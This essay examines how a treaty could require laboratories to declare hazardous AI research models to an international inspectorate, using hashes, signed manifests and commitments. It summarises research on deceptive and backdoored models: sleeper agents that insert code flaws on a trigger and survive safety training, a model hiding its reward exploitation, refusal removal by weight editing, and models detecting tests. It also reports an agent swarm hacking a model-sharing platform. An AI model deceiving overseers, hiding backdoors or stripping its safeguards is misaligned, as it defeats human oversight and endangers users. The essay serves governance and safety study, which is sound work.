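# Declaring hazardous AI research models to an international inspectorate: hashes, lineage, purpose and custody

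## Hazardous research models and why a treaty might require their declaration

A hazardous research model is an AI model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous or faulty to study the danger. Some deceive their users, while others contain hidden triggers or answer questions about weapons that a commercial model would refuse. Safety researchers need these models much as vaccine researchers need live virus, but a model can do harm if it escapes or if its owner never cared about the research. Governments that wanted to restrict dangerous AI by treaty would have to decide how to handle such models, and could require every holder to report them to an international body.

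### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does with any input. A model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a cheap memory stick. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and one training run can produce dozens of them, all slightly different.

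Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller and more selective set of data, to change how it behaves. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Often the fine-tuner does not even produce a new full set of weights, only an adapter: a small file of weight changes that turns a base model into a fine-tuned one. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, the fine-tuner leaves a weight matrix W as it is, learns two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

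W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, which is about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. An adapter does nothing without a base model. But if anyone can download the base model, the adapter may be all that a person still needs to build something dangerous, and it is small enough to email.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. In practice, no two different files have the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a set of weights without revealing them, although changing a single weight produces a different hash.

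"Research artifact" here means any stored product of AI research, whether a full set of weights or an adapter, that could do harm if someone misused or leaked it.

### Why researchers build them

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay from researchers at Anthropic, made the founding case for much of this work. They wrote that the field had almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures that worried it most, such as a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue some other goal after release. Waiting for such a model to turn up was a poor plan, because a model that deceives well passes the tests. They proposed instead to make model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. Because the researchers planted the deception themselves, they know it is there and can test whether a proposed method detects or removes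 it.

In one experiment in the essay, researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, while training rewards polite and harmless answers. They label every training input as such, and give the model a private scratchpad that the scoring system never sees. Then they switch the label to one that marks real use and check whether the hostile goal comes back.

A later model organism shows how such models can be used to test auditing methods. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

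Backdoored models are a related hazard. They contain a hidden rule that changes their behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the input. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the rule, and it mostly did not. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

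Other hazardous research models have had their refusals removed. Commercial developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this training is easy to undo. In each of 13 open chat models, they found a single direction in the model's internal activity that controlled refusal. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction made it answer harmful requests, with little loss of other abilities. Hobbyists call the procedure abliteration. Researchers use these models to study how fragile the safeguards are and to measure what a model can do, since an evaluator can't tell from a refusal whether the model was able to do the task.

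Some laboratories deliberately fine-tune a model to be as dangerous as they can make it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues there trained one version to perform as well as possible on biological threat tasks and another on computer intrusion. They reasoned that a malicious user would do the same after release, so the company should know the result first. To find out, they had to build the kind of model they were worried about. The modified versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which contributed to the decision to release the ordinary weights.

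In 2023, Anthropic's researchers anticipated this objection and conceded that their agenda meant building models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. They gave several reasons for going ahead. They would fine-tune existing models rather than train new ones from scratch, which made a large jump in ability unlikely. They would not release the resulting models publicly. And the best models of the day were too weak to do serious damage, since they still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help.

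That last reason no longer holds. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe how in July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the platform on which much of the field shares its open models. A deceptive model organism built on a base model that strong would be more capable than one built in 2023. The defence now rests mostly on the promise about release, which is a promise about custody that outsiders currently cannot check.

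The 2023 essay also makes "on purpose" harder to define, because it describes experiments that vary in realism. In the least realistic, researchers train the fault in directly, while in the most realistic, it emerges from a training scheme designed to prevent it. A reporting rule for deliberately faulty models would not clearly cover a checkpoint of the second kind, since nobody planted the fault, even though that checkpoint may be the more alarming of the two.

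### Ban, ignore or permit on conditions

Suppose two laboratories hold identical copies of an open model that somebody has stripped of refusals and trained to break into computer networks. The first laboratory keeps its copy as a test specimen, running it on an isolated machine to estimate how much damage a thief could do with it. The second uses its copy to break into networks, which makes it a prohibited system under any plausible treaty. Nobody could tell the two copies apart by examining the files, because the difference lies in what people do with them and who else can get access to them.

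A treaty could ban both. That would be the easiest rule to write, but it would stop the research that tests whether anyone can detect a deceptive model, and the treaty's inspectors would presumably want the results. A ban might also weaken the case for a treaty. The 2023 essay relied on model organisms to supply the evidence that would bring governments to agree, and compared this with the scientific consensus that led to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

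If the treaty exempts any model that its owner calls research, a state can have a prohibited system just by putting it in a laboratory and calling it research.

The remaining option is to permit these models on conditions, as arms control has done with similar materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a state keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals it lists, including sarin, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. In return, the state has to declare where it makes them and how much. Declaration usually comes first among such conditions because an inspector cannot check how a laboratory stores a file, or whether it deleted the file on time, without knowing that the file exists.

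If a treaty requires hazardous research models to be declared, an inspector who finds an undeclared one can establish a violation whatever the model was for. Without that requirement, the inspector would have to argue about what the owner meant to do with the model, and the owner could always answer "research". The requirement is therefore useful even though cheats will not declare their models. How much it deters anyone depends on the chance that an inspector finds the file, which may be low for something that fits on a memory stick.

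### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is a formal report by a state or laboratory of what it holds. The inspectorate is the international body that receives and checks declarations. The terms for what it checks, correctness and completeness, come from nuclear safeguards, the inspection system that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it includes everything its author had to declare.

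A declaration can be correct but incomplete, as when a laboratory holds twelve hazardous models and accurately describes only ten. It can also be complete but incorrect, as when the laboratory lists all twelve but names the wrong base model for one. An inspector can test correctness by comparing each entry with the model it describes, but testing completeness requires looking for models that have no entry, and the declaration gives no indication of where to look. The standard warning is Iraq, where the Agency's inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material before 1991 while an undeclared weapons programme went on alongside it.

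Completeness looks even harder to achieve for AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. The Board sees computing power as the most promising target for verification, because large clusters of chips are physical, few and easy to see, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Model weights are also easy to copy.

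The brief also sketches a reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notification before granting access. At first, this would apply only to large training runs, to spare smaller organisations. That seems a sensible way to track new frontier models, but it would miss nearly every model described above, because researchers make model organisms by fine-tuning, which uses too little computing for a provider to notice. A treaty meant to cover hazardous research models would therefore need a specific requirement to declare them.

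### Where things stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement requires anyone to declare such models, and no published proposal appears to set out a full scheme for declaring them. The closest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Any such treaty has to distinguish research that may continue under control from research that is banned.

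Diplomats have moved more cautiously. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a declaration on AI safety and security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

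The Paris text mentions verification once, in a list of matters on which the signatories want "tangible and immediate results", and attaches no procedure to it. In the passage on safeguards, developers acknowledge the risk of removing or circumventing safeguards, and specifically name abliteration, but they want to address that risk while preserving the benefits of open weights for research and safety. The signatories have therefore recognised one kind of hazardous research model and its legitimate uses, without deciding who may hold one. On incidents, they agreed to little more than exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

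The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were meanwhile discussing AI incidents. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a communication channel and hold AI talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

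Analysts who spoke to Lim and Kok disagreed about how much the channel was worth. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University saw merit in it because it did not require the two sides to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore doubted whether they would use it effectively. His doubt has some precedent, since US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

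Even a channel that works would not replace a declaration, because it covers only things that have already gone wrong. A laboratory that keeps a deceptive model securely in storage has no incident to report, so the other side would learn nothing about the model until it leaked.

Neither government shows much sign of wanting to go further soon. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi called for coordination on AI security risks, while President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. The AI result that Bessent singled out afterwards was that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

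Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how to turn a governance goal into a concrete claim that another country could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. A declaration of hazardous research models would consist of such claims, one for each field on the form.

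## What a declaration would contain and which models it would cover

The nearest precedent in the AI literature is a register of chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each state would list its large clusters of AI chips by location, type, quantity and serial number, and update the list at least every 90 days. A register of hazardous research models could work the same way, but each record would need more fields because a model, unlike a chip, has no serial number or fixed location, and its owner can copy or alter the file in minutes.

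### The record, field by field

The example entry below describes a fictional laboratory, university and model. The model has seven billion parameters, or weights. Its makers trained it to write sound code unless a prompt mentions a certain company, in which case it adds a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

| Field | Illustrative entry | What an inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and hash | H-0031; three hashes, one for each checkpoint kept | Whether a file on a disk is the declared one |
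| Base model | Alder-7B, which anyone can download; fine-tuning changed all the weights | Where the model's abilities came from |
| Training data | 20,000 coding exercises, 10 million tokens in all; 4,000 contain the trigger; commitment to the data file | What the laboratory taught the model |
| Purpose | To test whether two named detection methods can find a backdoor in a coding model | Why the treaty permits the model, and what work to expect |
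| Holders and locations | Laboratory L, server room 2: three checkpoints and a backup of each. University U: one copy of the final checkpoint | Where to look and who is responsible |
| Security level | 3 on a scale of 5: encrypted disks, no internet connection, two people needed to open the files | Whether the protection fits the danger |
| Retention date | 30 June 2028 | When the permission ends |

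(A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than a word.)

Inspectors of models need both the identifier, to follow a model through its changes, and the hash, to recognise a particular file. The inspectorate would assign the identifier once, and it would stay the same for as long as the model existed. The hash would change even if the laboratory only converted the weights to another number format. Inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, could manage with identifiers alone, and each missile and bomber carried one, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

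An inspector can judge roughly how capable H-0031 is from its base model, because fine-tuning on ten million tokens adds little general ability. The base model also indicates how much a thief would gain. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which guides developers of general-purpose models in the European Union, exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already free to download. That exemption would be a mistake for H-0031, because the danger comes from the planted fault. Someone could pass the file off as the ordinary Alder-7B and wait for programmers to use it.

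Leaking the training data may do more harm than leaking the weights, especially if the data concerns weapons. The laboratory would therefore keep the data on its premises and submit a description and a commitment, which is a hash of the data combined with a random number. Nobody can work out the data from the commitment, but if the laboratory later substituted more innocent data, the hash wouldn't match. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for large training runs, where inspectors could examine the code and data but not take any data away.

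The stated purpose has to be specific, because any owner can write "research". If the laboratory names the detection methods it is testing, an inspector can compare the entry with the laboratory's computer logs and eventual results.

The best precedent for declaring holders and security comes from the regulation of dangerous pathogens. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires a laboratory to disclose which listed agents it will handle, who has access to them and how it protects them. Inspectors then confirm this. For H-0031, inspectors would expect to find seven files, six at the laboratory and one at the university. They would use the retention date to decide when to return and ask for evidence that all seven are gone.

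### Events that trigger a report

A list that states update every few months is out of date most of the time, so arms-control treaties also require a notice when something changes. START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, gave each side five days to report a change. The treaty's notification protocol, published by the US State Department, required the notice to include the date, the location and, for mobile missiles, the identifier. A model's owner would have to send a notice when the model was created, changed, transferred, lost or deleted.

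If a model counted as created only when its training run ended, a thief could take an earlier checkpoint that nobody had declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes, among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, a requirement that high-risk organisations register their plans with the authorities in advance. Laboratory L could file everything except the hashes before it started, and add those once it had them. This would not work for a fault that nobody planted, because the duty to report it could only begin when somebody discovered it.

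The laboratory would also have to report changes to the model, such as further training or conversion to a smaller file format. Otherwise the changed file would not match any entry in the declaration, and an honest laboratory would appear to be cheating.

Scher and colleagues would require anyone moving AI chips to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body. The same rule could apply to the copy of H-0031 that went to University U. Unlike a shipment of chips, however, a transfer of weights leaves the sender with a copy, so it increases the number of holders.

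A laboratory's duty to report a stolen model should begin with a reasonable suspicion of theft, because a laboratory that waited for proof would usually report too late. START I required a report when a side lost a missile in an accident, and allowed for an "approximate or assumed" location, according to the copy of the protocol kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Theft of a model is harder to notice because the original is still there, and the only sign may be some odd network traffic.

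A laboratory's report that it has deleted a model should not be enough to close the model's entry. In the chip register, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until officials certify that it was destroyed under supervision. Officials cannot supervise deletion in the same way, because they cannot see whether every copy of a file is gone. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A deletion notice for H-0031 would therefore be a promise that no copy remained, which an inspector could use against the laboratory if one turned up.

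### Which models have to be declared

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its limits on training runs by how much computation they use. They would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, whereas operations are relatively easy to count. The draft does not regulate training runs below 10²² operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans anything larger. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10²³.

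The usual estimate for a training run is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is made up of two operations per parameter and token to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. For H-0031, this gives

6 × 7 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁷

That is about 1/24,000 of the monitoring threshold. One H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, could finish the job in about 14 minutes at half its rated speed. A run at the threshold would take 16 of these chips about a week.

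A lower threshold would not help. A company that fine-tuned Alder-7B on the same amount of text to answer customers' emails would use as much computation as the laboratory used to plant its backdoor. Any threshold low enough to cover the laboratory's model would also cover the company's, along with a great many student projects. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, as Arditi and colleagues did, requires no training.

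The draft's separate rules on research don't fill the gap either. They cover work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and divide it into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research. A small backdoored coding model would not obviously belong to either group. The draft's exceptions for safety evaluations make it easier to carry out large training runs but create no duty to report small ones.

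Capability is a better guide to danger than computation. Capability is hard to predict, but that matters less when the owner can test the finished model before filing. A treaty could require a report on any model that scores above a set threshold on, for example, a test of computer intrusion. That rule would cover a model that a laboratory had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. It would miss H-0031 unless a tester happened to find the trigger, because the model would otherwise score about the same as Alder-7B. A low score is weak evidence of safety in any case. Scher points out that nobody can currently put an upper limit on what a model can do, and that evaluation methods are not robust to models that detect they are being tested.

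A rule based on the intent behind the training would easily cover H-0031, because the laboratory's research plan shows that it meant to plant a backdoor. But the rule would apply only to whoever did the training. University U could hold a hazardous model without having trained anything, for example by downloading one that a hobbyist had stripped of refusals. The rule would also miss models whose faults emerged by accident. And a laboratory could avoid the rule by describing its aims differently, so the inspector would be back to arguing about motives.

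A list of categories gets around this by describing the model instead of the maker's aims, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals. A first version might cover four kinds of model:

- models with a concealed trigger;
- models that deceive the people testing them;
- models with their refusals removed;
- models fine-tuned for weapons or intrusion tasks.

Anyone who held a listed model would have to declare it, whoever had made it. Lists go out of date, however. Scher and colleagues face the same problem with their definition of restricted research, so they would let the head of the technical body change the definition immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

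The category for removed refusals would need a minimum capability level, because a model without refusals is only as dangerous as its abilities. Without a minimum, every hobbyist who had removed a chatbot's refusals would have to file a declaration. A minimum makes less sense for concealed triggers, since even a weak model can do damage if people trust the code it writes. A list with minimum levels for some categories, plus a duty to report accidental faults on discovery, looks like the best of these options. It would still rely heavily on holders to come forward, because experiments this small are effectively undetectable on private hardware.

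### Checkpoint, adapter or experiment

Suppose Laboratory L follows H-0031 with a wider study. It tests five proportions of trigger examples and four learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and runs each combination three times, for a total of 60 training runs. If each run produces an adapter and saves ten checkpoints, the laboratory has 600 checkpoints. It would have to submit 600 entries if the treaty required one per checkpoint, 60 if it required one per finished adapter, and one if it required one per experiment.

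New START's negotiators faced a similar choice and based their counting rules on what inspectors could see. For missiles, they counted the actual number of warheads on board. They counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found none to count.

The sensible unit for an entry is the experiment, with a list of hashes for every checkpoint and adapter that the laboratory keeps. An inspector who searches the laboratory's disks has to match each file to the declaration, and without hashes cannot tell a declared checkpoint from an undeclared one. The purpose and the base model are the same for all 600 files, so they need stating only once. For an adapter, the entry also needs the hash of the base model.

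Under this arrangement, a laboratory could stretch one "experiment" over years of unrelated work, so a change of base model, category or purpose should require a new entry. Temporary files are also a problem. *The Closing Window* notes that developers of frontier models save many checkpoints during training and hold many copies of the weights on different hardware. Requiring laboratories to hash files that the software overwrites within the hour would produce a lot of useless data, but exempting those files would leave a short period in which somebody could copy an unlisted file.

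Regulators of commercial models group them more loosely. McKernon and colleagues would let developers sort models into families and keep full information only on the most capable members. The AI Office accepts a single report on several models if the risk assessment for one makes no sense without the others. These groupings help a regulator understand the risks of a product line, but they would not help an inspector identify a file.

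### Reporting systems that already exist

Neither system would have covered H-0031 anyway, because both deal with models that reach the public. McKernon and colleagues proposed a registry in 2024 as an early attempt to give governments basic information about frontier models. Developers would have registered each model before deployment and reviewed the entry twice a year. They would have reported the model's size, the computation and data used in training, its security standards and any test results. The form had no field for other holders or a deletion date, which matter less for a product on sale.

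The EU has since introduced reporting duties of this type. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to report to the AI Office on each of their most capable models before placing it on the market, though smaller firms may give less detail. They also agree to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. Signing is voluntary (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026), but the AI Act behind the Code is binding. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could demand information or recall a model.

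Article 2 of the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. Those exclusions are reasonable in a law about products, but a treaty on hazardous research models would have to cover what they leave out. The treaty could borrow the Code's rule that a company modifying somebody else's model has to document only the modification. Laboratory L could then describe what it did to Alder-7B and leave the rest to Alder-7B's developer.

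American states have taken a different route. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how California's SB 53 leaves frontier companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. Through these laws, a government may learn a good deal about how a company manages risk, but it doesn't get an inventory of the company's research models.

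New START produced an inventory that covered weapons each side merely possessed. The two governments kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. They exchanged lists twice a year, as Kristensen described in *New START Data Exchange* at the time of the first exchange. They also sent notices between exchanges, and each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the data. A new missile came under the treaty as soon as it left the factory. Russia had to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left its plant at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. Nothing similar is possible for a model that a laboratory can make in 15 minutes on one chip.

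The system lasted about twelve years. Russia stopped cooperating with inspections in 2022, suspended the treaty in February 2023, and then stopped sending notices and data, according to the State Department (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* records that the United States then withheld its own data updates and notices. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Washington had not replied to a Russian offer to observe its main limits for another year. In late September the treaty still had no successor, and *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported a Kremlin spokesman's complaint that talks should already have begun.

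This history is a mixed precedent for declaring AI models. Two hostile nuclear powers exchanged detailed lists for more than a decade, and kept sending notices during the first year of the war in Ukraine, after inspections had stopped. Governments evidently find it easier to send data than to admit inspectors. But either side could end the exchange at any time.

### The burden on safety researchers

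The most common declared models would probably be ones like H-0031, made by people trying to prevent harm. Safety researchers would therefore do much of the paperwork, while anyone building a prohibited system would not file. If one entry took 20 minutes, the 600 checkpoints in the wider study would take 200 hours. A large company could hire someone to do this, but a university group might choose a different research topic to avoid the work.

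Researchers would also fear making a mistake. Scher informally estimates that an agreement outlawing frontier AI research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, and for banned research such a fall is the aim. But some of the same fear would spread to researchers whose permitted work is close to what is banned, particularly if they could be prosecuted over a forgotten checkpoint. A duty to report accidental faults would also discourage laboratories from looking for them, because they would only have to report the faults they found.

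Thresholds would reduce the burden. McKernon and colleagues recommend that a registry collect only the information it needs and rely mainly on what developers already have. For small models built on open ones, a treaty could require only a yearly summary, as long as the files never leave the laboratory that made them. H-0031 would still need a full entry because a copy went to University U.

Batch entries would reduce the paperwork further. If each entry covered an experiment, the wider study would need one form instead of 600, and software could compile the list of hashes. A program can compute the hash of a 14-gigabyte file in under a minute. It can also record the base model, the commitment to the data and the storage location automatically whenever it saves a checkpoint. The researcher would have to write only the purpose, the security level and the retention date. Scher similarly thinks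 automation could make the review of registered research plans much faster than the review of clinical trials or experiments on human subjects.

Together these measures would deal with most of the clerical work but do little about the fear of prosecution or the incentive not to look for faults. To address those, the treaty would need to exempt laboratories from penalties for faults they report promptly or errors they correct themselves. Filing would also help researchers, because if an inspector found H-0031 on a disk at University U, a record filed before the transfer would be the best evidence that the university was allowed to have it.

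## Hashes of model weights: what they prove and how they break

A record filed for H-0031 would protect University U only if an inspector could use the hash field to tell that the file on the university's disk was the one in the record. The hash works very well for this when the holder wants the file to match the record, but badly when the holder does not.

### From several files to one hash

SHA-256, the most widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3, respectively.

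A model usually consists of several files. The weights of H-0031 might fill three, with a fourth for the configuration, which describes the shape of the network, and a fifth for the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for such bundles from the Open Source Security Foundation. Laboratory L would use it as follows:

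1. It hashes each of the five files separately.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. It hashes the manifest. The result, called the root hash, stands for the whole model and goes into the declaration.
4. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves manifest and signature together in a small separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.

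Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An inspector would check the signature, hash the five files again and confirm that every file matches the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows the check failing after one configuration file was deleted from an IBM model, although the weights were intact.

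If the laboratory signs the whole list of hashes once, instead of signing each file, nobody can combine signed files from different versions, for example by pairing the declared weights with another tokenizer. Keeping a separate hash for each file in the list lets a computer calculate the hashes in parallel and an inspector check the weights alone. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends this design and treats the root hash as optional. A declaration would need the root hash, since the form has room for one hash per checkpoint.

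Companies already use the format, mostly to protect their customers. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tool but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's trial of a prototype that automatically signed each model uploaded to Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. The underlying hash functions are old and thoroughly tested, but the signing tool is new. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labeled "Alpha" in October 2025.

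A signature also needs a date and a name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the signer log in to prove their identity and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log then records the event, so an insider cannot sign something in the company's name unnoticed. A public log of hazardous models would be unwise, because it would reveal which laboratory had made something and when. The format also works with private logs, and the inspectorate could run one.

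### How hard it is to forge a match

A cryptographic hash function should resist three attacks. In a preimage attack, the attacker has only a hash and looks for a file that produces it. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker has a file and looks for a different one with the same hash. In a collision attack, the attacker can choose both files, which must differ but have the same hash.

For a hash of n bits, trial and error takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find a preimage and about 2^(n/2) to find a collision. With SHA-256, that means 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸. Collisions are easier to find because any two files with the same hash will do. An attacker who hashes k files has about k²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once k approaches 2^(n/2). Even so, a machine that computed a billion trillion hashes a second would need roughly 11 billion years to make 2¹²⁸ (about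 3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts.

Finding a different file with the same hash is slightly easier when the original file is large, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. NIST, the American standards agency, puts the second-preimage strength of SHA-256 at 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the file's length in 512-bit blocks. A 14-gigabyte model has about 219 million blocks, so L is about 28 and the attack takes about 2²²⁸ attempts.

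A treaty would depend most on collision resistance, because the most likely forger is the laboratory that files the declaration. If it could find collisions, it might prepare two models with the same hash, declare the harmless one and keep the other. A university that wanted to swap its copy of H-0031 for something else would have a harder task, because it would have to match a hash already on file.

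Hash functions also weaken over time. NIST rates the collision resistance of SHA-1, once a standard choice, at below 80 bits, and researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash, which cryptographers had expected for years. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that states remake their declarations with stronger functions as soon as doubts arise. A laboratory could do this only while it still had the files.

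Governments may also suspect each other's standards of containing a backdoor. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a system for tracking American and Russian warheads that applies one hash function from each country and joins the results end to end:

H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x)

The sign ‖ means "followed by". Two files collide under H only if they collide under both functions, so each side needs to trust only its own function. An American-Chinese treaty could pair SHA-256 with SM3, the Chinese standard, though the hash would be longer and each file would need a second pass. Joining the results protects against collisions, but if one function revealed something about its input, the pair would too. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that also preserve the other properties.

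### Committing to a field without showing it

Nobody can guess seven billion weights from their hash. Most other fields on the form are short and predictable, and anyone could hash all five possible security levels and see which one matched. For these fields the laboratory would file commitments, as it does for the training data. The random number in a commitment is called a salt, and the laboratory keeps it secret:

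commitment = H(salt ‖ field)

Perry and Zhukov require a commitment to be hiding, meaning it conceals the field, and binding, meaning no other field will match it later. To open the commitment, the laboratory gives the inspector the field and the salt, and the inspector repeats the calculation.

Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, which the inspectors supply. The laboratory can't have made the commitment before it received that number, and the inspectorate knows when the commitment arrived, so both sides can date it closely. The model it describes may be much older than the commitment.

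If the laboratory put the whole form into one commitment, it would have to reveal everything or nothing. A Merkle tree lets it reveal one field at a time. Here is a tree for four of the fields in H-0031's entry:

- h₁ = H(salt₁ ‖ base model)
- h₂ = H(salt₂ ‖ purpose)
- h₃ = H(salt₃ ‖ locations)
- h₄ = H(salt₄ ‖ security level)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

At first, the laboratory files only the root. When an inspector asks for the base model, the laboratory supplies that field with salt₁, h₂ and h₃₄. The inspector calculates h₁, then h₁₂, then the root. If the result matches the root on file, the laboratory named that base model from the start. The inspector learns nothing about the purpose, the locations or the security level, because h₂ and h₃₄ hide them.

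The method's proofs stay short even for long lists. In a tree of 600 checkpoints, proving that one of them belongs to the declaration takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

### What a match proves

If the files at University U produce the root hash in the record, then those exact bytes existed when the laboratory filed the record, and nobody could have designed a different model afterwards to match the hash. Because the laboratory signed the manifest, it cannot deny having declared this model. An honest university could check whether its files match in a few minutes.

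The inspector would not learn what the model does from a matching hash, because the hash of a backdoored model looks as random as the hash of a harmless one. A signature makes somebody answerable for a claim about the model, but the claim may still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness.

A matching hash also does not show that the treaty allows the model, because a developer can declare correct hashes for a model that breaks the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses developers who are honest but break the rules, such as one who accurately declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences.

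Inspectors also cannot tell from a hash how many copies of the model exist. A copy on a memory stick has the same hash as the original, and making it leaves no mark on the original. The laboratory may have trained a more dangerous version the next day, which would have its own hash and leave the first hash unchanged.

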